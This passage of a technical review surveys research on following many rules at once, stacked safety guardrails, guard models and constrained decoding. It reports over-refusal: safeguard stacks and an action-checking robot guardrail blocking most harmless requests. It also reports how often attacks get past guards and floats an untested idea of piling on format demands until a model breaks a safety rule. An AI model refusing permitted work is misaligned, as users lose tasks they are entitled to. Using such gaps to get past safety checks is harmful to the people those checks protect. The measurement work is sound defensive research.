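The results differ even for the same model. When the number of rules rose from one to three, the share of individual rules that Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied fell from 90% to 72% in Vasileva's test but rose from 59% to 60% in Xu and colleagues' test. The model's trouble with answer tags may have exaggerated the fall in Vasileva's test. Task selection may have hidden a fall in the other test, because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy all its rules within eight attempts. A hard rule is more likely to pass that filter alone than with two others, so the three-rule tasks probably contain easier rules. Going from one rule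 to three may also be too small an increase to show a decline. In the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better with three rules than with one, and declined only when given more.

ManyIFEval has neither problem to the same degree, so its result seems the most trustworthy of the three. In its tests, adding rules raised ε a lot for weak models and slightly for strong ones. However, its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and its tests include at most ten rules.

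### Longer lists

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects to all tests of this kind. When several rules govern one text, each new rule also makes the text harder to write, so a falling score could reflect the harder task as much as the model's ability to handle many rules. Kutomanov instead uses rules that can't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless list of words and a table of replacements, and has to copy the list, replacing each word that appears in the table. Each word to be replaced is a separate trial with one correct result. Kutomanov ran 642,430 such trials on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 1 to 256 rules.

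Even with this separation, adding rules raised ε. Each doubling of the table lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by about 0.43, which multiplies ε by roughly 1.5 while ε is small. The model made errors even more often on rules late in a long table. At 256 rules, all nine of its answers lost their structure completely.

A rise of this size greatly affects retries. The next table compares a constant ε with one that rises at Kutomanov's rate. It assumes that ε is 1% when there are ten rules and that failures are independent.

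| Rules k | Mean attempts, constant ε | Rising ε | Mean attempts, rising ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.6 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 3.5% | 18 |

The last column is a warning rather than a forecast, because swapping words is very different from writing a reply to a customer, and stronger models may get worse more slowly as constraints are added.

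Kutomanov defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules at which it still gets a given share of replacements right. For GPT-4o mini at 95%, this was 37 or 38 rules. The 95% applies to single replacements, so if a text needed one replacement for each of 37 rules and errors were independent, only 15% of texts would be free of errors. Kutomanov also describes a test by Eliav with 10 to 160 format rules. By 80 rules, the share of answers without any violations was practically zero for all five models, so no realistic number of retries would reliably produce a compliant answer.

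### Measuring rules together

Harada and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict how often a model follows all its rules at once from its success rates on single rules. Across six models given ten rules, multiplying the rates for rules tested one at a time gave estimates that were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points when the rates were measured with all ten rules present. GPT-4o followed all ten rules 21% of the time, while the estimate was 54% (0.94¹⁰) using rates measured one rule at a time and 20% (0.85¹⁰) using rates measured with all ten present.

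The product law therefore worked well here, unlike in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prediction concerned a single model, and there was less room for whole responses to fail at once. But the law only worked with values of ε measured on responses to the full list of rules, and anyone who has those responses can count how many satisfy every rule.

The researchers also used logistic regression to predict joint compliance from the number of rules alone. About 50 prompts for each number of rules were enough for a stable estimate. Extrapolating to more rules was less reliable. The model's predictions for ten rules were off by 3 points on average when it was trained on prompts with up to nine rules, but by 15 when it was trained on prompts with up to five.

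Averages can also hide a clash between two particular rules. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, models wrote short Python programs under up to six style rules, one of which limited lines to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the line limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when all six rules applied. The model followed every rule in 67% of programs with three rules, 48% with four, 29% with five and 1% with six.

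A conflict between the line limit and just one other rule would produce almost this pattern. If the rules were drawn at random, both rules would appear in 20% of three-rule prompts, 40% of four-rule prompts, 67% of five-rule prompts and all six-rule prompts. The researchers don't identify a cause, but the other rule is most likely the one that requires a copy of the MIT License, a standard legal notice that people often paste in with very long lines. GPT-4o followed all six rules 68% of the time, so it was possible to follow them all together. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retries would have been nearly useless, but a program that inserted the notice with short lines might have solved most of the problem.

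### Reasoning instead of retrying

Letting models reason before they answer helped a great deal, although telling them to plan did not. Harada and colleagues found that, with ten rules, o3-mini's joint compliance rose from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high effort. When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3.5 27B, its joint compliance on their format tasks rose from 22% to 38%. The planning instruction may have failed because at least two of the three models tested with it already reasoned at length without it.

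With reasoning, responses from the Qwen3.5 models grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. A system could make about eight attempts without reasoning for the same number of tokens. If every task were equally hard, at least one of the eight would satisfy all the rules 87% of the time, compared with 38% for one attempt with reasoning. The real success rate would be well below 87% because tasks in this benchmark varied widely in difficulty. Of the 1,168 tasks in one analysis, 36% were too hard for any of the 14 models. The researchers didn't test whether eight attempts would still do better than one attempt with reasoning. Unlike extra attempts, reasoning can turn a prompt that always fails into one that sometimes passes.

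### Rules about meaning

The second half of Xu and colleagues' benchmark is especially useful because it includes semantic instructions, which resemble safety rules more than word counts do. It contains 1,471 tasks with up to 20 requirements each, such as keeping a persona, staying within a set scope or admitting the limits of the model's knowledge. Three language models judged the requirements that no program could check.

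Models satisfied 91% of these requirements, compared with 38% of the format rules. They still satisfied all of a task's requirements less often as the number grew, from 76% of the time for tasks with one to three requirements to 28% for tasks with 15 to 20.

Joint compliance fell more slowly than the product law predicts. On tasks with seven to nine requirements, models satisfied each requirement 92.5% of the time. If failures were independent, joint compliance would be about 54%, but it was 64.5%. On the longest tasks, the same calculation, done for each model and then averaged, predicts about 9%, a third of the observed 28%, though this group had only 24 tasks. Xu and colleagues saw a smaller excess over the prediction on their format tasks and attribute it to some tasks making every rule harder to follow. The same explanation would fit here, and if it is right, retries would help less.

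These figures depend on the judge. For the same responses, the average task pass rate was 68% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 61% with GPT-5.5. All three judges agreed on 90% of the individual requirements, which is only moderate agreement because most requirements pass anyway.

Harada and colleagues could measure a judge's accuracy because programs could check all their rules. At ten rules, 21.3% of one set of responses complied fully according to the programs, but GPT-4o as a judge passed 65.7%. The judge must therefore have passed at least 56% of the noncompliant responses. GPT-4o is an old model, and language models are known to be bad at counting characters, so a current safety monitor should do better. But a company that estimated s with such a judge would think its system needed few retries, even though most of the accepted responses broke a rule.

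### From format rules to safety rules

None of these benchmarks tests the safety rules of a deployed assistant, and three differences make their violation rates a poor guide.

Format rules apply to every response, whereas most safety rules forbid something that an ordinary reply wouldn't contain. A reply about a late parcel always has a word count, for example, but has no reason to include medical advice. In Kutomanov's experiment with eight replacement rules, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, and practically all of them right when the text contained 64 different words. This suggests that a long list of safety rules that seldom apply may be much easier for a model to follow than a short list of format rules that always apply.

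Safety violations also depend more on the request than format violations do, as when a customer asks how many tablets to take. Best-of-5 sampling gave less than half of the expected gain on format rules, and it could easily give a smaller share on safety rules for the prompts that matter most.

The third difference is that a safety rule may conflict with what the user wants. Vasileva included 444 prompts whose rules couldn't all be satisfied, to see which rules models would break. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, models included the word at least 73% of the time and respected the ban at most 7% of the time. When one rule banned digits and another required them, models usually obeyed the ban. Models therefore don't automatically give prohibitions priority. Vasileva suggests that an attacker could exploit this by adding format demands until the model breaks a safety rule,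 but did not test the idea.

The models are also changing quickly. Vasileva tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Xu and colleagues tested models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6. Newer models now exist, including GPT-6 Astra. In the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, GPT-5.2 broke 77% of individual rules at k = 8, while GPT-5.5 broke 20%. Because rates can differ this much between models, a developer has to measure ε and s again for each new one.

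## Experiments on stacked guardrails

The number of harmless requests a stack of safeguards refuses depends on how much the safeguards' mistakes overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this on a stack of seven and found that the stack refused many harmless prompts that each safeguard allowed when run alone.

### Seven safeguards around one model

The model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Two of the safeguards were filters that looked for unusual wording in the prompt. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The fifth was a guard model, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The other two safeguards changed how the model answered. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusal. The other made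 four copies of the user's prompt, each with about a tenth of its characters altered, had the model answer each copy, and returned a refusal or an answer according to the majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and on 400 from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a prompt or the model declined it.

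| Safeguards in use | Refused, 100 matched prompts | Refused, 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Either wording filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Altered copies | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, separate refusals combined | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, predicted under independence | 81% | 97% |
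| All seven, running together | 83% | 99.5% |

When each safeguard ran alone, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 matched prompts. The formula for compounding false positives predicts 81 refusals. The full stack refused 83 prompts, including the same 60 and 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On OR-Bench, the stack answered 2 of 400 prompts.

### Refusals that no single safeguard causes

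Safeguards that alter generation can produce this result. For example, Vicuna might answer a question if only some of its letters are changed, or if only a cautious system prompt is added, but refuse if both are done. Filters that only read a prompt can't produce this result, because a prompt that passes each filter separately also passes all of them together.

This is Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation for the gap. They don't report how often those two safeguards refuse harmless prompts as a pair, which would test the explanation directly. The guard model is clearly not the cause, because the gap remains without it. The other six safeguards refused 56% of the matched prompts when run separately and 82% when run together. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes react to the altered generation, but this fits less well with their description of the stack, in which the probes read the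 original prompt before anything changes it.

Monitors that only read finished drafts wouldn't interact like this. But a company that uses a cautious system prompt alongside its monitors can't calculate the combined false refusal rate from separate tests, because the prompt changes the drafts the monitors see.

### Was 81% the right prediction?

The 81% figure counts the model's own refusals seven times. Even without safeguards, Vicuna refuses 8% of the matched prompts, and every safeguard's rate includes those refusals. Multiplying the seven rates treats that one 8% chance of refusal as seven separate chances.

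If b is the bare model's refusal rate, rᵢ is the rate with safeguard i, and each safeguard also refuses whatever the bare model refuses, then

share answered under independence = (1 − b) × the product of (1 − rᵢ)/(1 − b) over all seven safeguards

With b at 8%, this gives 32% answered and 68% refused. The assumption is sound for the filters, because they leave the model's own refusals in place. It is less certain for the safeguard that uses altered copies of the prompt, because the model might answer an altered copy after refusing the original.

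Much of the overlap between the safeguards' refusals comes from the model's own refusals. Correcting for these lowers the predicted coverage from 81% to 68%. The separate refusals covered 60%, so the remaining overlap is modest. On OR-Bench, the same correction lowers the prediction from 97% to 92%, close to the 90% that the separate refusals covered. Independence was therefore a reasonable approximation for these safeguards' separate mistakes.

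It approximated the assembled stack poorly. The 81% and 83% figures nearly match by coincidence, because the first is too high and the second includes refusals caused by interaction. The 95% confidence interval for the stack's rate is 74% to 89%, which includes 81% but not 68%.

### What the extra safeguards bought

The guard model provided almost all the protection. In the main set of attacks, 74% succeeded against the bare model, 3% against the guard model alone and 2% against the full stack of seven safeguards. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. Without the guard model, those six refused almost as many harmless prompts as the full stack but let 57% of attacks succeed.

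Relying on the guard model alone would still be risky, because its failure rate was 19% against a second kind of attack, compared with 3% against the first.

### Would retries have helped?

The experiment did not include resampling, and retries would probably have let few more prompts through. The filters and probes check the prompt, so their results would be the same on every attempt. Only the guard model also checks the response. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) argues that judging the input alone is the main cause of over-refusal in guardrails for models that take images and text, because the model might have answered a risky-looking request with a warning or safe advice. The paper's alternative uses the model's activations to predict whether the output will be harmful. Filter-and-resample also checks the output, but only after generating a complete draft.

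The 83% figure can't be used as an estimate for an ordinary service, because everyday questions, such as one about a late parcel, don't resemble harmful requests, and because Vicuna is far weaker than current models. Repeating the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, was uninformative because that model refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts without any safeguards. With all seven safeguards, it refused every prompt in both sets.

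Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of 805 ordinary instructions. At the same threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts. The early-layer probe distinguished two harmless collections from each other better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics. A developer who gives each of 100 monitors a small share of an overall false positive limit needs to set the thresholds on the service's own traffic, or the false positive rate may exceed the limit.

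### The same guard in different domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on examples from eight domains, such as finance, law and social media. They built the examples from more than 150 published policies, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. Their main score is F1, which combines the share of violations a guard catches (its recall, R) with the share of its rejections that are correct. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the false positive rate follows from the two published scores:

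r = 2R/F1 − 1 − R

The next table applies this formula to four of the stronger guards. The results are rough. For a few weak guards, the formula gives rates above 100%, probably because the published scores are averages over several risk categories.

| Guard | Finance | Law | Messaging | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1% | 3% | 39% | 81% | 84% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 4% | 11% | 48% | 37% | 54% |
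| MDJudge 2 | under 1% | 2% | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | under 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% | 72% |

A simpler comparison supports the high figures. A monitor that rejected everything would score an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced set. WildGuard scored 66.4 on examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the best of all 19 guards scored only 67.9 on examples based on the EU AI Act. High recall on these examples is therefore weak evidence that a guard can tell violations from harmless material.

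Some of the difference between domains comes from how the researchers made the harmless examples. They generally changed a harmful text just enough to make it safe, which left much of the alarming wording in place. For finance, they instead had a model write harmless requests from scratch, and these were probably easier to recognise as harmless. A single false positive rate can't describe a guard across all domains, and the rate in a vendor's test may differ greatly from the rate on a customer's traffic.

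A guard can also have a low false positive rate because it rarely rejects anything. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance violations. On the social media examples, the average guard caught fewer than half of the violations.

### Checking the request, the plan or each action

A guardrail's position also affects the mistakes it makes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. A guardrail could check the user's instruction, the robot's complete plan, or each action just before the robot carried it out. Each guardrail ran alone, so the study compares positions and designs but doesn't test stacking.

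Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, wrongly blocked 2.7% of 300 harmless instructions when it checked the instructions themselves, but 21.7% when it checked the plans GPT-4o made from them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, the rates were 2.7% and 18.4%. The researchers suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. With GPT-4o, the guard also missed more malicious instructions at the plan stage (44%) than at the instruction stage (40%).

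The table shows how false positives affected the robot's work with GPT-4o as the planner. All the guardrails in it read only text.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harmless tasks intercepted | Harmless tasks completed | Guardrail's own time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.8% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 0.1–0.6 s |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 0.1–0.6 s |
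| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.4% | 63.8% | practically 0 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 91.0% | 11.3% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe and AgentSpec both check every action, which gives a guardrail more chances to make a mistake, so that alone doesn't explain RoboSafe's 91%. AgentSpec matches actions against fixed rules, while RoboSafe has a language model reason about each one. RoboSafe missed only 7% of malicious instructions, compared with 80% for AgentSpec, but neither would be a good choice for a household robot.

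After intercepting an action, RoboSafe can prompt for a corrected one instead of ending the task, much like re-asking. This rarely let the robot finish a harmless task. The robot completed 11.3% of all tasks, so even if every completed task had involved an interception, only about one in eight intercepted tasks would have succeeded.

The delay depended heavily on the planner. With RoboSafe, harmless tasks took 4.5 times as long as without a guardrail when GPT-4o made the plans, and 20 times as long when DeepSeek did. For the Llama Guard and EMBGuard variants, the ratio with GPT-4o was between 0.96 and 1.15. Intercepted tasks can end early, which can push the ratio below 1 and make a guard that wrongly stops many tasks appear fast.

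### One guard for many rules

A developer can give one guard the whole list of rules instead of stacking monitors. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this with Jev and other decision models. Each request described a coding agent's proposed action, such as deleting a file, and most models checked the action against all the rules in a single request. Beno analysed 23 rules against hazardous actions and counted a harmless action as interrupted if the model flagged it under any of them.

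With one-sentence rules, Jev 1.14 had a false positive rate of 2.5% per rule, but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Beno then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. The share of harmless actions interrupted fell to 4.8%, while the share of violations caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Moving a threshold can't improve both rates. The examples raised the share of violations caught for all 23 models in the comparison and lowered the false positive rate for 21 of them.

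The following results show how poorly the rate per rule predicts interruptions. The prediction assumes that mistakes are independent across the 23 rules.

| Model and rule text | False positives per rule | Predicted interruptions | Actual interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, definitions only | 2.49% | 44% | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14, with examples | 0.83% | 17% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions, with examples | 1.24% | 25% | 11.5% |
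| Liquid d1, with examples | 1.39% | 28% | 24.2% |
| Liquid d1-ultra, with examples | 0.23% | 5% | 6.0% |

Liquid d1-ultra made far fewer mistakes per rule than Jev but interrupted slightly more harmless actions. One reason is that the per-rule rate also counts mistakes on hazardous actions, which a model may flag under the wrong rule as well as the right one. Mistakes may also cluster on the same actions. Beno therefore recommends measuring interruptions per action.

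The improvement from examples may be somewhat overstated. The correct answers followed the fuller version of each rule, so some answers marked wrong with the short version were reasonable readings of a vague sentence. The actions were synthetic, only 252 of them were harmless, and Beno works for a company that is building such a gate. Still, the improvement held in new scenarios, where examples cut Jev's interruptions from 15 of 60 harmless actions to 4. With examples, Jev took 120 milliseconds per request and cost $0.46 per thousand requests.

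### Does accuracy fall as the list grows?

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) trained a guard to read policies of 1 to 100 rules and list the ones an agent had broken. In 89.5% of all test cases, the largest version correctly judged whether the agent had broken any rule, compared with 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules. It listed exactly the right rules in about 77% of cases, both overall and for the longest policies. This suggests that a guard trained on long policies can handle them almost as well as short ones, although the cases differed in more than length.

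The guard's scores imply a false positive rate of about 3% for a whole policy. Each monitor in a stack of 100 independent monitors would need a rate of 0.03% to match that. But the guard's training and test cases came from the same process. On DynaBench, a test that uses rules written by other people, its false positive rate was about 21%.

Jev, which judged each rule separately, showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging about 23% of the compliant cases in AdaGuard's own test but only about 5% in DynaBench. The comparison does not show a general advantage for joint or separate verdicts, and it suggests that familiarity with the rules matters at least as much as whether they are judged together.

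Guards without such training may handle long lists of rules less well. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduced DynaBench, reports that the general-purpose model Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

A guard may also reach its verdict without relying on the listed rules. *LPG* (2026) describes a test that takes cases that violate a rule and deletes only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". The small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. If a company relaxes a rule, its guard might therefore keep rejecting drafts that the company now wants to allow.

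### One call or many

Separate calls let a guard check one rule at a time, but errors and delay can add up. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) presents a small guard that judges one policy per call with 90.1% accuracy in 22.5 milliseconds. A hundred calls in sequence would take about 2.3 seconds, which could be acceptable for many services. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle, because even if the guard wrongly flagged only 5% of compliant cases, 100 independent checks would reject 99.4% of drafts that comply with every rule.

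Splitting a policy check into several calls doesn't always make each input shorter. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), one guard needs ten calls per social media post, one for each type of harm, and every call includes the full policy.

The closest direct comparison of the two approaches comes from grading, not safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judging each criterion in its own call with judging the whole rubric at once. Separate calls cost 1.82 times as much for one language model and 1.56 times as much for another. Cost rose far less than the number of calls, partly because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Accuracy differed significantly in only 2 of 27 comparisons. If safety rules behave similarly, a developer could start by checking all the rules in one call and give separate calls only to those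 the guard handles badly.

A guard can also select the relevant rules before checking a draft. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that first searches a tree of policies for the one that applies, then judges the case against it. A reply about a late parcel might skip the detailed policy on medical advice, so that policy could not cause a false positive. In tests on 7,033 cases, the guard found the right policy 93.1% of the time and judged safety correctly 93.7% of the time. Judging took 58 milliseconds on average, and the full process took 240. If the guard chooses the wrong policy, it may never check the rule that a draft breaks, and so miss the violation.

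## Enforcing constraints during generation

Constrained decoding can prevent a violation during generation, whereas filter-and-resample discards the output and generates another. It works best for rules that a program can check on unfinished text, such as a format or a list of banned words.

### Token masking on a small example

Constrained decoding usually works by token masking. Before sampling each token, the software identifies which tokens could still lead to a text that satisfies the rule. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to 1.

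Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, use a model that writes only eight sentences, all equally likely, to show a flaw in this method. Each sentence starts with "Adam" or "Poorva", then "loves" or "hates", then "dogs" or "cats". The rule allows only one sentence about Adam, "Adam loves cats", but all four about Poorva.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
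|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adam 50%, Poorva 50% | Adam 50%, Poorva 50% |
| Adam | loves 50%, hates 50% | loves 100% |
| Adam loves | dogs 50%, cats 50% | cats 100% |
| Poorva | loves 50%, hates 50% | loves 50%, hates 50% |
| Poorva loves, or Poorva hates | dogs 50%, cats 50% | dogs 50%, cats 50% |

Masking never produces a forbidden sentence and needs only one attempt. But it produces "Adam loves cats" 50% of the time and each sentence about Poorva 12.5% of the time. Filter-and-resample would produce each of the five valid sentences 20% of the time, which matches their shares among the model's unconstrained outputs that follow the rule.

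The distortion arises at the first word. Both names can lead to a valid sentence, so the mask leaves them at 50% each, even though only a quarter of the sentences about Adam are valid. The correct probability of each next token is proportional to

P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

where c is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to complete the text validly. This gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for Adam and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Poorva, or 20% and 80% after rescaling. Masking treats c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

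Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, and a real model has too many of them for this to be practical. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the exact calculation is #P-hard even for a rule that only fixes the length of the text, meaning it is among the hardest counting problems.

Masking can still be much better than no constraint. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), enforcing a format rule and a validity rule raised the small model Qwen3-4B's accuracy on letter puzzles from 22.4% to 33.4% in one setup. Masking also adds little delay. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* measured 8% more time per token than unconstrained generation.

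Its guarantee fails if the model reaches the length limit before finishing the text. For example, a model writing JSON can keep opening braces, each of which it could still close, until it has no tokens left. In the same paper's tests of function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, only 95.3% of JSON outputs satisfied the rule, even with four texts running in parallel. A stricter mask, which excludes tokens from which the text can't be finished in time, raised this to 100% and took 10% more time per token than unconstrained generation.

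Many checkers can also detect only that the text has already broken the rule, not whether a valid ending still exists. In an example from Lipkin and colleagues, no word may be longer than five letters, and the model has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every word is still short enough, but the text has no natural continuation.

### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

If the rule is an arbitrary program, masking may have to run it on more than 100,000 possible tokens at every step. Lipkin and colleagues' method draws a token first and checks it afterwards. Each step works as follows:

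1. Draw a token from the model's distribution and check it.
2. If it breaks the rule, remove it and draw again from the remaining tokens. Keep the first token that passes.
3. Continue drawing until a token passes again, but use this second round only for counting.
4. Estimate Z, the total probability of all valid tokens, as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1). Here ψ is the combined probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass, and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

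After "Adam", the true Z is 0.5, because only "loves" is valid. The estimate is 1 in a quarter of cases, 0.5 in another quarter and 0.25 in the remaining half, so its average is also 0.5.

The tokens the method keeps have the same distorted distribution as under masking. The system can correct the distortion using the estimates of Z. It writes several texts in parallel and multiplies each text's weight by the estimate at every step. From time to time, it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones. "Adam loves cats" gets an average weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while every sentence about Poorva gets 1, which cancels the excess of sentences about Adam. This procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, approaches the correct distribution as the number of parallel texts grows, but is only approximate with a few.

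On a pattern-matching task, drawing tokens before checking them took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking. Drawing first usually meant checking only two or three tokens per step.

Lipkin and colleagues also compared their full method, which generated five texts in parallel, with a filter that removed invalid texts from ten complete drafts. When writing an agent's goal in a formal planning language, their method was right 52.8% of the time and took 2.6 seconds, compared with 20.5% and 4.6 seconds for the filter. On database queries, it was barely more accurate than the filter (60.8% versus 60.0%) and took longer (5.3 seconds versus 2.8). The unconstrained model was right 53% of the time on queries but only 3% on goals, so the full method improved accuracy much more on the task where correct drafts were rare.

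### Constrained adaptive rejection sampling

Parys and colleagues keep the exactness of filter-and-resample but use each attempt to make later ones more likely to pass. Their method, CARS, works in three steps:

1. Draw a text from the model, leaving out every beginning that earlier attempts have ruled out.
2. Deliver the text if it satisfies the rule.
3. Whether or not it does, go back over its valid beginnings and find every next token that would have broken the rule. Rule out all these continuations and subtract their probability from future draws.

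Suppose the first draft is "Adam loves dogs". Simple adaptive rejection sampling would rule out only that sentence. CARS also finds that "hates" can't follow "Adam", so it rules out all three forbidden sentences at once. The model's probability of starting with "Adam" falls from 50% to 20%, and every later attempt passes.

CARS removes only invalid texts, so valid ones keep their relative probabilities and every accepted output follows the exact distribution. Parys and colleagues also prove that the acceptance probability never falls from one attempt to the next and the expected improvement per attempt never grows. A system can therefore stop updating once the gains become small.

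Tests of CARS included fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on many altered input files. The language model wrote the initial files. In some of these tests, simple adaptive rejection sampling still rejected more than 99% of drafts after 1,000 samples, while CARS reduced rejections to between 70% and 95% after 100. At those rates, a valid file still takes about 3 to 20 attempts on average. In one test with XML, a data format, CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid files. Neither plain rejection nor simple adaptive rejection produced 100 within 2,000 attempts.

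CARS helps least when invalid outputs don't start the same way. If a rule requires a particular token in position 20, each failed attempt rules out only one of a huge number of possible sequences for the first 19 tokens. On one SQL fuzzing task with the Qwen models, no exact method produced 100 valid files within the limit.

CARS also can't apply what it learns from one prompt to another. Most pharmacy customers ask different questions, so any saving would have to come from retries within a single request.

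### Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output, which already satisfies the rule, and revise it repeatedly. At each step, the system keeps the beginning of the current text w up to a random point and has the model rewrite the rest with masking. It then replaces w with the new text w′ with probability

min(1, [P(w′) · q(w | w′)] / [P(w) · q(w′ | w)])

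P is the unmasked model's probability of a text, and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current text is w. If the system rejects w′, it keeps w for that step.

In the simplest version, each proposal is an entirely new text generated with masking. In the eight-sentence example, masking proposes "Adam loves cats" four times as often as any particular sentence about Poorva, although the model is equally likely to write either. The system therefore always accepts a change from Adam to Poorva but accepts the reverse only a quarter of the time. The share of outputs about Adam starts at 50%, then falls to 31% after one step, 24% after two and 22% after three, approaching the correct 20%.

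Every output satisfies the rule as long as the masked text does, and the distribution gets closer to the correct one with more steps. But the method provides no way to measure how close it is after a given number of steps. Ten steps take about ten generations, so plain rejection takes less computation if more than about a tenth of drafts pass. On the database test files described earlier, ten steps replaced about 250 attempts. When the researchers used the files for fuzzing, the best version of the method reached 33.7% of the database program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking.

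Parys and colleagues ran all these methods on two tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Distribution | Generations per database query | Correct queries | Generations for 100 valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | Distorted | 1.00 | 52.5% | 100 |
| Plain rejection | Exact | 2.06 | 57.6% | 793 |
| Simple adaptive rejection | Exact | 1.39 | 57.4% | 220 |
| CARS | Exact | 1.11 | 57.8% | 183 |
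| Adaptive weighted rejection, 10 parallel texts | Approximate | 10.00 | 56.7% | 1,000 |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | Approximate | 10.00 | 56.9% | 1,000 |

Masking was less accurate on database queries, which shows that the distortion can matter in practice. The other five methods were too close in accuracy to rank. Each query had its own prompt, so CARS carried nothing over between requests, but it still avoided nearly half of the generations that plain rejection needed.

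### What early checks can save

Abandoning each draft at its first error, as described earlier for checks in chunks, saves much more than half the tokens used on rejected drafts if errors tend to come early. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant must return order details as a 300-token JSON object, and only 20% of drafts are valid. In 90% of the invalid drafts, the error appears at the tenth token, and in the rest at token 200. A request takes five attempts on average, so checking only finished drafts takes 1,500 tokens. If the system stops at the first error instead, a failed attempt takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 tokens on average, and a request takes 4 × 29 + 300 = 416.

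Format errors often appear at the start of an output. On one programming task, Parys and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned a combined probability of about 36% to two opening tokens that cannot start a valid answer.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a prefix check can reduce the number of draws in principle. Its ideal checker determines whether a partial text can still be completed without breaking the rule. In one example, a model writes D random binary digits and the rule allows only zeros. Rejecting whole strings until one passes takes 2ᴰ · D digit draws on average, while checking each digit and redrawing the wrong ones takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million draws compared with 40.

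A prefix checker can make an intractable task tractable. Suppose the model has to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice only takes addition, but finding a valid one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. With the ideal checker, the system can go through the list using at most two checks per number.

But the proof assumes a checker is available. The checker must decide whether a partial choice can still reach the total, which is as hard as the original problem. The result is useful for rules such as JSON syntax, where a program can quickly check whether a valid ending exists.

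Real prefix checkers also make mistakes, and they may detect a problem only after several bad tokens. Botta and colleagues therefore let the system backtrack up to a fixed number of times. When a trained checker predicts an error, the system erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices and continues.

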